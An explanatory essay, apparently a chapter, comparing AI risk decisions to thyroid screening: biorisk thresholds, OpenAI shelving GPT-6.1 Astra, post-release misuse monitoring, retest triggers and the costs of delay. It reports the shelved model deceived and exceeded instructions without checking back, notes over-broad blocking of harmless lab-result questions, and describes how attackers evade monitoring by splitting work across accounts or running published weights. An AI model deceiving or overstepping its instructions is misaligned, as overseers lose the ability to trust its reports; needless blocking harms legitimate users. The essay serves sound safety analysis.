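Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to complete difficult scientific tasks with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were.

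The estimate of time saved rose by nearly 80% in seven weeks, though such estimates are rough. Mowshowitz accepts the verdict, but he expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, which would suddenly change what the models can do. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His doubt seems justified, because the exercises measure what people can do with a model using today's methods, and a better method might appear only after release. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of Anthropic's evidence comes from the model's failures in exercises with people. If a later model stopped making those mistakes, the company would lose most of its evidence that the model was safe.

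*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the two thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. Doctors already do something similar with subclinical hypothyroidism, giving different advice for a TSH of 6.5 than for a TSH of 12. Intermediate levels would also help answer Mowshowitz's question about what higher score would have changed the verdict, provided Anthropic set the levels before running the tests.

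### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

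OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The problems would have mattered most in that kind of work, where nobody is there to notice that the model has exceeded its instructions.

Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The two decisions concern different kinds of problem. A developer can limit a dangerous skill by blocking certain requests or choosing who may make them. Deception is much harder to block because it could occur in any task. If a model is deceptive, its good test results are also harder to trust.

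A false alarm would probably have done less harm too. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so by shelving its successor OpenAI gave up only the successor's improvements over Astra.

When a company shelves a model, the outcome can't show whether the decision was right, because the model causes no harm to customers whether or not it was dangerous. Similarly, a woman who takes levothyroxine for a TSH of 6.5 will never know if her thyroid would have failed without it. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove every risk, because the company's own staff may still use the model. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

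### Watching for symptoms after release

A doctor who decides not to treat a slightly high TSH asks the patient to come back if she feels worse. Similarly, an AI developer can monitor how people use a released model and investigate reports of misuse. For example, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development".

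Most suspicious requests, like most cases of tiredness, have an innocent explanation. Suppose that one conversation in a million is about making a weapon, and that a monitor flags 99% of those and 0.1% of all others. In 100 million conversations, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged conversation in 1,000 would be dangerous, so the developer would need a second, more specific check before blocking anyone.

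Monitoring can also miss the worst cases. An attacker may spread the work over several accounts or use different companies' models for different steps. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do.

A model's safeguards may also change after release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, now regularly repeats its BioTIER test. The test has 542 prompts, some of which a model should answer for ordinary users and some of which it should refuse. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that launch results became out of date for two models. Opus 5.5 went from answering 37.3% of harmless and borderline biology questions to answering 56.7% in one week, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7, from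 another company, went from refusing 88.5% of hazardous prompts to refusing about 80% in a month.

A developer should therefore decide in advance which changes will trigger another test.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer has altered the filters or standing instructions | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests |
| The model has new tools or access to new systems | Dangerous capabilities, using those tools |
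| Someone has found a new jailbreak or a better way to use the model | Safeguards and capabilities, using the new method |
| Monitoring has found misuse or unauthorised action | Similar situations, and the tests that failed to predict it |
| A new trial links test scores to practical ability | The threshold, then any model near it |
| Nothing obvious for several months | A short version of the whole battery |

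After its own incident, AISI followed the fourth row by testing models in 100 similar scenarios. The last row corresponds to the yearly blood test and guards against changes no one has noticed.

### When waiting is unsafe

The woman with a TSH of 6.5 can safely wait for her next test because any disease she has will probably progress slowly and levothyroxine can replace the missing hormone.

A released model is more stable than a thyroid in one way, because its abilities don't grow unless the developer changes it. But users can suddenly find a much better way to use it, and its successor may be far more capable. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A yearly test would be far too slow to catch such a change.

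Treatment is also less dependable for AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly, which is enough to stop rude replies or bad advice. But it can't take back instructions that a weapon-maker has already copied, or recall weights that somebody has published or stolen.

A severe AI harm is better compared with newborn screening, where doctors don't wait for symptoms because the damage can be permanent. The Dutch programme has nearly four false alarms for each case of central disease. Under the decision rule, that makes sense if missing a case is at least 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and most parents would put the ratio higher.

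### The case against delay

Caution can also do serious harm. If holding back a model caused a three-month delay in a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, about 2,500 more people would die. Those deaths would be as irreversible as deaths from a weapon, although the victims would be much harder to identify.

Even a restriction can affect many people who pose no threat. When Fable 5 came out, a patient who asked what a TSH of 6.5 meant might have had her question sent to a weaker model. By August, Anthropic had reduced such diversions by about 85%, and it named interpreting laboratory results as one task that should now work better. By the company's own later standard, then, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. But Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the broad block was probably the less harmful mistake.

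Another objection is that delay by one company may achieve little if attackers can use a rival's model. The two leading companies took different positions in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. If a rival's model is just as capable and less protected, holding back a model prevents less harm than M suggests, and honest users still have to go without the model.

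This objection is weakest for the most capable models. Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities not available anywhere else, and a rival's weaker model would not have provided them.

If every high score led to a long delay, a developer could also be tempted to run fewer tests or choose easier ones. It can reduce this temptation by deciding beforehand which results call for a repeat test, which call for a restriction and which are serious enough to stop a release.
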